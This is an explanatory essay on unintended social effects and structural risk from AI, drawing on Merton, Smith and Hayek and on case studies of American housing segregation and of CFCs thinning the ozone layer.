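# Unintended effects on society: what history and social science teach for the governance of AI

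## How results that nobody intended come about

An unintended effect is a result that the people who caused it were not trying to bring about. A traffic jam is an everyday example, since drivers create it together when each is only trying to get home. Social scientists use the idea to explain markets, languages, segregated cities and some wars. Since the late 2010s, writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it too, because some of the harms they worry about could happen without a faulty machine or a malicious user.

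People often confuse "unintended" with "unforeseen", "unforeseeable" or "undesirable". An effect is unforeseen if those who acted did not expect it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have expected it with the knowledge of the time. Whether it is undesirable is a separate question. An effect can also be foreseen but unintended. The owner of a steelworks, for example, knows that soot from the chimney will blacken the washing in the next street, but he did not build the chimney for that purpose.

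The sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject its first systematic treatment in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), where he warned readers not to assume that unanticipated consequences are bad. Later writers mostly said "unintended" instead, as if the two words meant the same thing. Frank de Zwart objected to this in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) because it hides the harm that people foresee and accept in order to get what they want. The distinction matters in practice because research and warnings may be enough against a harm that nobody expected, but when everyone involved already expects the harm, another warning adds little and a remedy has to change their reasons for acting.

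### Order without a designer

Much of the early thinking about unintended results concerned useful institutions. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982) traces the idea from medieval scholastics through David Hume and the Scottish Enlightenment to the economists Carl Menger and Friedrich Hayek. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave its best-known statement in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), where he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".

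Ferguson wrote that the man who first claimed a field and meant to leave it to his heirs did not realize he was laying the foundation of civil law. Nor did the man who first lined up behind a leader realize he was setting an example of permanent subordination, under which greedy men would later seize his possessions. Unintended results could therefore be bad from the start. Ferguson also distrusted stories about wise founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus. He thought people see a constitution that works and credit somebody with planning it, although people had learned what it would do only from experience.

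Nine years later Adam Smith, in *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries of Such Goods*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, described an investor who looks only to his own security and gain. Because he puts his capital where the produce is worth most, he raises the revenue of the whole society, and an "invisible hand" leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". The claim is more modest than its reputation, since Smith wrote only that the investor "frequently" serves society this way, and that society is not always the worse for his not intending it. Smith also made exceptions, such as the Navigation Act, which protected British shipping for the sake of defence. He thought that some of its rules may have come from hatred of the Dutch but were as wise as if they had been carefully deliberated, which would make them an example of a legislature doing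 good it did not intend.

An example in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shows how strangers coordinate. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or one source of tin fails, the price of tin rises. Most users never learn which of these happened, and they do not need to. They use less tin, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without anyone ordering them to.

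In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1964) grouped language, morals, law, writing and money as things that people once credited to a single inventor or an explicit agreement. Though a firm defender of markets, he did not claim that undesigned order is good in itself. If everyone prefers a larger income for the same effort, some kind of order will follow, but it will be beneficial only if people also keep to rules of morals and law. He wrote that some of these rules need enforcement because each person would gain by ignoring them.

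### Why people fail to foresee

Merton's essay is mainly about effects that surprise people, and he named five obstacles to foreseeing them. Adriana Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity as another, though it fits well enough under ignorance, the obstacle Merton put first. Ferguson's first landowner is a fair example of ignorance, since he had never seen a legal system and could not have guessed that he was starting one. Merton added that ignorance is often reasonable, because finding things out takes time and energy, and people have to act before they know everything.

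Error is different because people may have the information but reason badly from it, most often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. Smith's chapter is about an error of reasoning by lawmakers. They shut out foreign goods to make the nation richer. Capital then moves into making goods at home that the nation could have bought more cheaply abroad, and Smith argues that the value of the country's yearly produce falls as a result. His extreme case was wine made from grapes grown under glass in Scotland, at about thirty times the cost of imported wine.

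Another cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that he does not consider what else the act will do. Merton's own example was Smith's investor, which shows that a narrow view can turn out well for other people.

Basic values can also keep people from foreseeing consequences, when they act because they believe something is right and consider the consequences irrelevant. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little because they believed that God required it. This made them rich, and their wealth weakened their asceticism.

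The last obstacle, which exists only in human affairs, is that a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that wealth would gather in ever fewer hands while workers sank into misery. Socialists spread this prediction, workers organised, and according to Merton their organisations slowed the process Marx had described.

Merton gave two warnings, which apply to historians as much as to the people they study. The first is that it is hard to show that an act caused an outcome. He asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States could be attributed to Prohibition. Some of it might have happened anyway, and we cannot observe the same country without the ban. The second is that it is hard to know what people intended, because they often supply a purpose afterwards to fit the result, like the rider in Merton's essay who falls off his horse and says he was only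 dismounting. A company in court has a strong reason to say that it never meant the harm, while its critics are tempted to see a plan behind every bad result, a habit Ferguson complained of. Minutes and letters written before the outcome are therefore better evidence of intent than later accounts.

### When everyone can see it coming

Economists explain the soot from the steelworks, which none of Merton's obstacles explains, as an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. In a collective action problem, each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off when all do it.

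Suppose ten firms draw water from the same lake. Each can discharge waste into it, which earns that firm 3 and does 5 in damage, shared equally among all ten. A firm that discharges alone bears 0.5 of the damage and comes out 2.5 ahead. If all ten discharge, each still earns 3 but bears 0.5 from every firm's waste, or 5 in total, so each loses 2.

| Firms that discharge | Result for each of them | Result for each firm that abstains | All ten together |
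|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | −12 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Whatever the other nine do, a firm is 2.5 better off discharging than abstaining. A conscientious manager who decides that her firm at least should stop, because the lake is already ruined, leaves it 2.5 worse off, at −4.5. All ten managers could know the figures in the table and still go on discharging, so the result does not depend on ignorance.

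A charge of more than 2.5 for each discharge would change the result, because abstaining would then be the better choice for every firm. An agreement to stop can also work. Each member gives up 3 but saves 0.5 for every firm in the agreement, so members gain once seven or more have joined. But each member would do better still if it broke the agreement while the others kept it, which is why Hayek wanted enforcement for rules of this kind. If the waste instead flows past the ten firms to a village downstream, the firms face no dilemma. Each keeps its 3, the villagers bear the damage, and no firm has a reason of its own to want a rule.

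The calculation holds conditions fixed, but in real situations they usually change. In a feedback loop, the result of a process changes the conditions that produced it. Some loops weaken the original push. When the price of tin rises, for example, people use less of it, and the price comes down somewhat. Other loops strengthen the push. If the nine discharging firms use their savings to cut prices, the tenth begins to lose customers and has more reason to join them. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it, describes another loop of this sort. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of dangerous loops among AI systems that adapt to one another, and adds that most safety research looks at one system at a time.

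A tipping point is a level beyond which a small further change sets off a large one that sustains itself. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A hundred people stand in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to the most cautious, who will join only once ninety-nine are. All hundred end up rioting. But if somebody who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens with a lone troublemaker. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, from the same decade, similarly shows that nobody can safely infer what people want from the pattern they jointly produce.

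### Structural risk from AI

In the 2010s, discussion of AI policy mostly sorted dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not want, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, such as committing fraud with a faked voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this sorting leaves out a whole class of harm. It draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, when the chain is often much longer. They proposed also asking how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances in which people make decisions. Risk that arises in this way is now called structural risk.

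Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the European railway network before 1914 as a historical example. Interlocking timetables made mobilisation fast and all-or-nothing, and on one prominent reading this pushed governments with largely defensive aims into a wider war. The trains ran as their builders intended. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates this kind of cause but cannot prove that it operated.

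AI could shape its surroundings in a similar way. Better sensing and data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, perhaps in a war fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

Surroundings also influence technology, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with a real event. An Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of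 cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more capable engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have been the same. One could just as well call it negligence, since particular people chose to switch off the brake. Most bad outcomes probably mix carelessness, bad intent and bad incentives.

The structural view differs from others in asking what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. To fit the definition, a harm must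 be one that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer meant) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The example of the ten firms clearly fits. Granovetter's crowd does not, because one different person would have prevented the riot. Perhaps it is fair to reply that nobody could have picked that person out beforehand, and that the underlying risk was a crowd so finely balanced that one person could make the difference.

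Usage is not settled either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies harms that can occur without a misbehaving system as "systemic risks". In finance, that term means the failure of a whole system through linked or similar parts, and it has a wider legal sense in the European Union's AI Act. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of the risks that earlier publications describe, records who or what causes each risk and whether it is caused on purpose. The publications agree on the cause and intent behind misuse but differ on competitive dynamics, where the most common combination of the two covers only 38% of the entries.

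AI developers have given structural risks little attention, even though the class now has a name. Shah and colleagues left these risks out of their paper because each may need its own approach and many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) said that the usual classification of AI risks still neglected them, six years after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about them. Evidence that these risks have caused harm is also limited. In March 2026, *How are AI agents used?*, a study of the software tools through which AI systems act on their own, judged that the structural risks of agents were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised. It did give reasons to expect trouble, since agents with similar training tend to act alike, act faster than people, and take people out of the process. Its judgement covers agents and not every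 use of AI, but it does mean that direct evidence was thin.

The best argument for looking at history is that many social scientists and historians spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody necessarily wanted, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them in the discussion of AI. Past cases can show how such outcomes come about and whether anyone managed to stop them, though not that AI will do the same. To learn this from them, we need to ask the same questions about each case: who acted and what they wanted; how their actions combined; who foresaw the result, and on what evidence; what changed it, if anything did; and what scholars still dispute, including whether anyone intended it.

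## Housing segregation in American cities

Black and white Americans have mostly lived in different neighbourhoods for about a century. In the metropolitan areas that Easterly studied in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009), nonwhite people made up 28% of the population in 2000, but less than 10% of residents in 35% of neighbourhoods. This separation matters because where a family lives affects which schools, jobs and doctors it can reach. In *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, Logan and Parman (2025) call segregation a central factor in explaining the social and economic gaps between racial groups.

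Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) shows that even mild preferences about neighbours can divide a town, though its residents may not want to live so far apart. It distinguishes three main processes that separate people by race: some people organise to keep others out, differences in income put rich and poor in different places, and individuals choose homes partly by who lives nearby. The article deals only with the third.

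### A line of stars and zeros

The experiment needs only a pencil, or coins of two kinds. Schelling went down a column of random digits and wrote a star or a zero for each, depending on whether the digit was odd or even. He got 35 of each. With an X for each star and an O for each zero, the line ran:

```
OXOOOXXOXOOXXOOXXXOXXOXXOOXXOOXXOOXXOXOXOOXXXOXXOOOOOXXXOOOXOOXXOXOXXO
```

Each star or zero stands for a person who wants at least four of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. People near the ends have fewer neighbours and want at least half of them to be of their own kind. At the start, 12 stars and 14 zeros are discontented.

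Discontented people take turns moving, from left to right. Each goes to the nearest point, measured by the number of people passed, where half their neighbours will be like them when they arrive. They squeeze in between two others, and the line closes the gap they left. Anyone who becomes content before their turn stays put, and anyone who becomes discontented during the round waits for the next one. Nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

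The first to move is the star second from the left, who has one star among five neighbours. It passes six people and settles between the eighth and ninth, where it has two stars among the four people on its left and two among the four on its right. After the first round eight people are newly discontented. After the second, by Schelling's account, everyone is content and the line looks like this:

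```
OOOOOOOOXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXOOOOOOOOOOXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXOOOOOOOOOOOOOOOOXXXXXX
```

(The finished line has 36 stars and 34 zeros, so a slip crept in somewhere, but the figures that follow do not depend on it.)

There are now six solid clusters with five borders between them. Everyone's neighbours add up to 540, a little under eight per person because people near the ends have fewer. At each border, ten pairs of unlike people live within four places of each other, and each pair counts twice, so 100 of the 540 neighbours are unlike and 440, or 81.5%, are alike. Thirty of the 70 people have no unlike neighbours. Yet people had asked only for half their neighbours to be like them, and alternating stars and zeros would have given them that, except for two people near each end who would have fallen just short.

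The clusters grow because of a feedback loop. Someone who moves next to their own kind makes that spot more attractive to others like them and less attractive to everyone else, and has the opposite effect on the place they left. Alternating groups of five would have satisfied everybody, but the groups that formed had about twelve members each. Schelling got between five and eight groups from other random lines, and changing the order of moves made little difference.

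A minority becomes more concentrated as it shrinks, even when its members' preferences stay the same. When Thomas Schelling randomly removed 17 of the zeros that represented minority residents in his model, all 18 that remained were discontented, and they gathered into a single block. A smaller group has fewer places where several members happen to live close together, so its members converge on the same few spots.

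### Checkerboards and mixed wishes

In the version that became famous, Schelling used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about a third of the squares empty. Each person now had up to eight neighbours in the surrounding squares, and moved to an empty square if fewer than half of them were from their own group. At first, 13 people, about a tenth of the population, had no neighbours from the other group. On one finished board, this was true of 54 people, or roughly 40%, and on another, two-thirds. Segregation was slight when people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, but it rose steeply as the share they wanted increased from 35% to 50%.

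He also modelled people who had no objection to the other group but wanted three neighbours like themselves. The two groups still separated about as much as before. Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, used a game-theoretic version in which everyone's favourite neighbourhood is half Black and half white. It still ends in complete segregation almost all the time, because mixed patterns are easier to upset than segregated ones.

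It is hard to say how closely people's real preferences match these. In surveys from the 1990s that Zhang cites, 60% of white respondents felt comfortable with a neighbourhood that was one-third Black, but only 45% were willing to move into one. Respondents may also give the answers they think researchers want.

A more technical worry is that the line experiment assumes a threshold. A person is just as unhappy with three like neighbours as with none, and just as happy with four as with eight. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare ran agent-based simulations in which people responded smoothly instead, so that each small change in the racial mix made a place slightly more or less attractive. High segregation appeared only with thresholds. They took survey answers to suggest that real people respond smoothly, and concluded that racial preferences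 alone may not explain segregation in American cities.

The reasoning is plausible, since a tiny change can make many people with a threshold leave at once, while a smooth response spreads departures out. Its weakness is that people with a threshold stop caring once they have enough neighbours like themselves, whereas people with a smoothly rising preference always gain from one more. Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in 2009 that smooth preferences can segregate a population too, and that a great deal depends on how much chance there is in people's choices. If families move mainly for a job or a bigger kitchen, slight racial preferences have little effect, but if they act reliably on small differences, the clusters return. Slight preferences can therefore still produce segregation, but nobody can use a checkerboard model to estimate the amount in a real city without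 first measuring how its people choose.

### When a neighbourhood tips

In the experiments above, each person's neighbourhood is centred on their own house. Schelling built a separate model of a neighbourhood with fixed borders, where people care about the overall mix of residents. Suppose 100 white and 50 Black people would all like to live there, but differ in the highest ratio of the other group to their own that they will accept. In each group, these limits are spread evenly from zero for the least tolerant person to two to one for the most tolerant.

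The 25 most tolerant people of each colour could live together contentedly in the neighbourhood. But a 26th white person would also be content there, so they move in. With these numbers, no group of Black residents of any size will accept more than 25 white neighbours, so the least tolerant Black resident leaves. That makes the remaining Black residents a smaller minority, so the next one leaves, and so on until the neighbourhood is entirely white. If more Black people had moved in first, it could have become entirely Black. A stable mixture is possible if people are more tolerant. For example, if there are 100 people of each colour and the most tolerant person of each colour accepts being outnumbered five to one, 80 of each can stay.

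Observers had described "tipping" of this sort since the 1950s, so the people involved did foresee it. In Russell Woods, a Detroit neighbourhood of about 700 houses, Black buyers bought a few houses in 1955, and according to the study Schelling cites, the third sale convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later Black families had bought 40 houses, and within another two years they were more than half of the residents. Schelling pointed out that expecting the change can help bring it about. White owners who fear being the last to sell will leave before the mix bothers them, and their leaving persuades others that the change is inevitable. This is the reverse of Merton's example from Marx, in which predicting a change slowed it.

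### Evidence from the census

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2007), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 residents, between 1970 and 2000. For each metropolitan area, they used two-thirds of the tracts to estimate the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the same rate as in the area as a whole. They then used the other third to check whether white population growth dropped suddenly just past that share. Using separate tracts for the check reduced the risk of finding a drop only because they had searched for one.

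In most cities, white population growth fell abruptly once a neighborhood's minority share passed a tipping point between 5% and 20%. The tipping point was higher in cities where white people held more tolerant racial attitudes, as the theory predicts. The drop was dramatic in Chicago in the 1970s, where white population growth was about 30 percentage points lower in neighborhoods just above a 5.7% minority share than in those just below it.

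Easterly used the same census data and concluded that the tipping model largely fails. His test covers the whole range of neighbourhoods, not only those near a break. If the model is right, neighbourhoods on the white side of the tipping point should stay white or become whiter, and mixed ones should lose their white residents. But he found more white flight from very white neighbourhoods than from mixed ones. Still, the white share fell by 50 percentage points or more in nearly a tenth of the 41,321 urban tracts with data for both 1970 and 2000.

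The two findings can both be true, because a break at one point does not prove that all neighbourhoods on either side of it behave as the model predicts. The minority share of the population in large metropolitan areas also rose from 18% to 36% over these years, and very white neighbourhoods may have changed most partly because they had the most room to change.

Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, studied where racial change took place. They grouped adjoining tracts with the same largest racial group into clusters, and found that in each census between 80% and 89% of people lived in a cluster of their own group containing at least five tracts. More than half of the tracts where the white share fell by 25 percentage points or more in the 1970s lay directly on the border between a white and a minority cluster. The figure rises to about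 80% when it includes tracts connected to the border by an unbroken chain of other tracts with declines that large.

This pattern resembles the line of stars and zeros, where people react to whoever lives nearby. A model of single neighbourhoods with fixed borders does not explain why change would concentrate at the edges of clusters. Davis and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tipping estimates separately for different parts of the metropolitan areas. The table shows the sudden change in white population growth just past the tipping point, as a percentage of a tract's initial population.

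| Tracts | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | −12.1 | −13.6 | −7.3 |
| Urban, in or near a minority cluster | −6.8 | −2.3 | −5.4 |
| Urban, farther away | −1.8 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Suburban | −13.8 | −19.6 | −3.3 |

In the 1970s and 1980s, the suburbs account for most of the effect. White people were moving into the suburbs rather than fleeing them, but they moved less often to suburbs with more minority residents. In city tracts far from a minority cluster, where the fixed-border model should work best, the effect in those two decades is too small to distinguish from zero. Even near the clusters it is modest, although a quarter of the tracts there changed drastically in racial makeup in the 1970s.

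The size of the break also depends on statistical choices. A 2024 draft by Davis and colleagues used a different method and estimated the tipping effects at zero, while the 2025 version stays closer to the method of Card and colleagues and finds small effects. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not causal, so it does not prove that racial preferences caused the clusters. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, by Bayer, Casey and colleagues, offers better evidence on individual behaviour. It compares homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race right next door with homeowners who got one slightly farther along the same block. Both Black and white owners were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door. This suggests that some people react to their immediate neighbours, as the stars and zeros do.

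### Segregation on purpose

In all of these models, people may live wherever they like. For much of the twentieth century Black Americans could not, and this is the main objection to using the models to explain segregation in American cities. Richard Rothstein (not the Rothstein of the tipping study) makes this objection at length in *The Color of Law* (2017), arguing that governments at every level deliberately segregated the cities.

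Baltimore passed an ordinance in 1910 that forbade Black people to move onto mostly white blocks, and other cities copied it. The Supreme Court struck down racial zoning in 1917, but some cities kept it, and others wrote rules on lot sizes and apartment buildings that kept out most Black families without mentioning race. Property owners added covenants to deeds to bar sales to Black buyers, and courts enforced them until 1948. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934 to insure mortgages, recommended such covenants in its manual for appraisers and generally refused to insure loans in or near Black neighbourhoods. It backed whole new suburbs on condition that the builder sold no house to a Black family. Public housing authorities built separate projects for each race, sometimes after clearing a mixed neighbourhood from the site.

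Merton warned that people invent purposes afterwards, but this evidence is strong because the purpose was written down in advance in statutes, deeds and manuals. It also undermines the starting point of Schelling's model, in which people simply have their preferences. By 1950 a federal agency had told white owners that a Black neighbour would lower the value of their houses, and the agency's refusal to insure loans helped to make that true. Estate agents could even cause tipping deliberately. In what was called blockbusting, they frightened white owners into selling cheaply by telling them that Black families were coming, and then sold the houses to Black families at a high price.

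Schelling had already conceded much of this. He wrote that his subject "might be put in third place", behind organised discrimination and economic separation. He ranked the three by the civil rights and social fairness at stake and left open which accounted for most of the separation, though people sometimes read the ranking as an estimate of how much each contributed. He also doubted that they could be clearly separated, since habit can substitute for organisation, and fear of punishment can keep people in place whether or not anyone would punish them.

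In *Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities* (2019), Allison Shertzer and Randall Walsh used neighbourhood data from large northern cities between 1900 and 1930 to estimate how many white residents left because Black migrants were arriving from the South. They estimate that these departures explain 34% of the rise in segregation in the 1910s and 50% in the 1920s. The Federal Housing Administration did not yet exist, so federal lending rules cannot have started the rise.

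That large share supports Schelling less than it appears to. Other causes must explain at least half of the rise, and covenants and local zoning were already in use. A family's departure also doesn't show how mild its motive was. A family that left because a single Black household had moved in was far less tolerant than anyone in the line experiment. It meant to live apart from Black people, though it may not have intended to divide a whole city for generations.

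A model can prove that a city can become segregated without strong prejudice, but not that prejudice was absent from a particular city. Racial covenants and mild preferences can produce the same housing pattern, so researchers have to read the deeds to tell them apart. Zhang quotes the economist Markus Mobius as saying that the basic tipping model can explain why ghettos persist but not how they formed. Richard Rothstein's evidence explains much of how they formed, showing that governments, lenders and white property owners did a great deal to create the pattern on purpose. Individual choices could then help maintain it after the rules were gone.

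In Schelling's models, a fully segregated city is stable because nobody wants to move first and be alone, so ending the discrimination or the income gap that created the pattern might not undo it. The United States outlawed housing discrimination in 1968. In polls that Easterly cites, the share of white people who said they would move if Black people came in great numbers fell from 73% in 1966 to 25% in 1997. Segregation has declined since about 1970, but Davis and colleagues note that it remains high in New York, Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia.

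## Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Nobody seriously claims that anyone meant to damage the ozone layer, whereas scholars still disagree about how much of American segregation people intended. The layer lies in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, where ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. When the layer thins, more of that light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The main cause of the thinning was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists developed to make refrigerators safer.

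### A gas that passed its tests

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. In Chicago, methyl chloride leaking from home refrigerators killed several people in the late 1920s. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, wanted a safer refrigerant. In 1928 its chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues made dichlorodifluoromethane, now known as CFC-12.

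Midgley and his colleagues put a guinea pig in a jar with the gas, and it survived. With the next batch, the guinea pig died. Four of their five bottles of one ingredient contained an impurity that produced phosgene, a poison gas, and they had happened to open the clean bottle first. Midgley later admitted that they would probably have given up if they had started with any of the others.

In 1930 Thomas Midgley showed CFC-12 to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it, which demonstrated that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable. The US Bureau of Mines ran longer tests, in which dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs breathed air containing 20% CFC-12 for seven or eight hours a day over about twelve weeks. Some had tremors, but the investigators found no serious injury. Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products for insurers, put the gas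 in its least toxic class.

Those results were broadly right, and CFC-12 was much safer in a kitchen than what it replaced. But the tests could not have shown the harm to ozone. CFC-12 is harmless to breathe because it hardly reacts with anything, and for the same reason it stays in the air for about a century, so a twelve-week test cannot show where it ends up. One leaking refrigerator would not have mattered, because the damage depended on the total that everyone released. The damage also happened many kilometres up, under ultraviolet light that does not reach the ground.

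Scientists in 1930 also lacked the theory to predict the harm. The physicist Sydney Chapman published the first good account of how sunlight makes ozone that same year, and nobody yet knew that a trace of another gas could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle. This was ignorance, one of Merton's obstacles, and the effect was probably unforeseeable at the time. Ignorance became a weaker excuse as companies went on to use CFCs in foams, solvents and spray cans, which release their gas by design. By 1974 companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, but the case for their safety still rested on their being neither poisonous nor flammable.

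### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs do not dissolve in rain, so over several years the winds carry them up into the stratosphere. There they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom (Cl). For CFC-12 the steps are:

```
CCl2F2 + ultraviolet light → CClF2 + Cl
Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
ClO + O → Cl + O2
```

In the second step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O3), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O2). In the third, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom to form O2, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. The single oxygen atom might otherwise have joined with O2 to make new ozone, so each round removes one ozone molecule and an atom that could have helped form another.

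The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which may eventually sink to the lower atmosphere and wash out in rain. Before then, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. At 10,000 molecules per atom, a kilogram of chlorine would remove about 13.5 tonnes of ozone. Sunlight keeps making more ozone, and chlorine lowers the level at which production and destruction balance. That level rises again if the chlorine goes away.

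### From a trace gas to a hole

The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs at a few parts per trillion. In 1971 and 1972, on a voyage to Antarctica and back, he found CFC-11, the other main CFC, in the air all along the route. He thought the gas would be useful for tracing how air moves, and in a 1973 paper he and his colleagues wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard". They were considering the gas itself at those concentrations, much as Midgley's testers had considered it in a room.

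Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. He and Mario Molina found that the only significant way it would be removed was destruction by ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had just worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a cycle, though they were considering other sources of chlorine, such as rocket exhaust. Molina and Rowland published the link to CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. They soon estimated that releases of about a million tonnes a year would eventually remove between 7% and 13% of the world's ozone.

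After 1974 the effect was foreseen, though still unintended. The producers answered, correctly, that the danger was a hypothesis, since nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories kept revising the reaction speeds used in the models, although the basic mechanism stayed the same. The case for urgent action looked weaker with each lower estimate, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s.

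In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average ozone in October, during the southern spring, had fallen by roughly 40% at their Halley Bay station between the early 1970s and 1984. The station had measured ozone since the 1950s. No model had predicted such a large drop. Shigeru Chubachi had presented low readings from a Japanese Antarctic station in 1984, but his record was too short to show a trend.

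NASA's satellite did record the ozone hole, according to Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data. Their account contradicts a popular story that the satellite's software threw the low readings away. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as probable errors, but it kept them. In 1984 the team noticed many flags over Antarctica and compared the flagged readings with those from the instrument at the South Pole, which showed a normal value of around 300. The South Pole readings later proved wrong. The team had submitted a conference summary before the British paper came out, and its maps soon showed that the loss covered the whole continent. The people who set the threshold had based it on what they thought possible, and this delayed them.

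The models had left out chemistry on the surface of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The stable chlorine compounds react with each other on these clouds and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which start a second cycle of ozone destruction. This cycle doesn't need single oxygen atoms because two ClO molecules combine with each other. In September 1987, measurements from a research aircraft flown into the vortex showed that ozone fell sharply where ClO rose.

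### Why the treaty worked

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft results. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates had agreed to leave the Antarctic hole out of their talks because its cause was unproven. The hole probably influenced them anyway, but the treaty formally rested on a prediction, which is unusual in the history of early warnings.

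Only about twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control production and trade without policing millions of refrigerator owners, but a few firms could also block or speed up the switch to substitutes. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and there was none while CFCs stayed cheap. A firm that switched alone would have lost customers. If a rule covered every firm, those best at making substitutes could expect to profit. Some critics have seen the prospect of profit as DuPont's real motive for supporting controls, though the company had opposed them for years.

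The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stop selling to them, so a country outside the treaty could gain little by hosting producers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their extra costs. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every country has since ratified the treaty.

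The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop CFCs from building up in the air. It required richer countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. CFC-12 lasts about a century, so roughly 1% of the total breaks down each year. In the late 1980s the air held about nine million tonnes of it, so about 90,000 tonnes broke down annually, while people released more than 400,000. Even if the whole world had halved its emissions, the total would have kept growing by over 100,000 tonnes a year.

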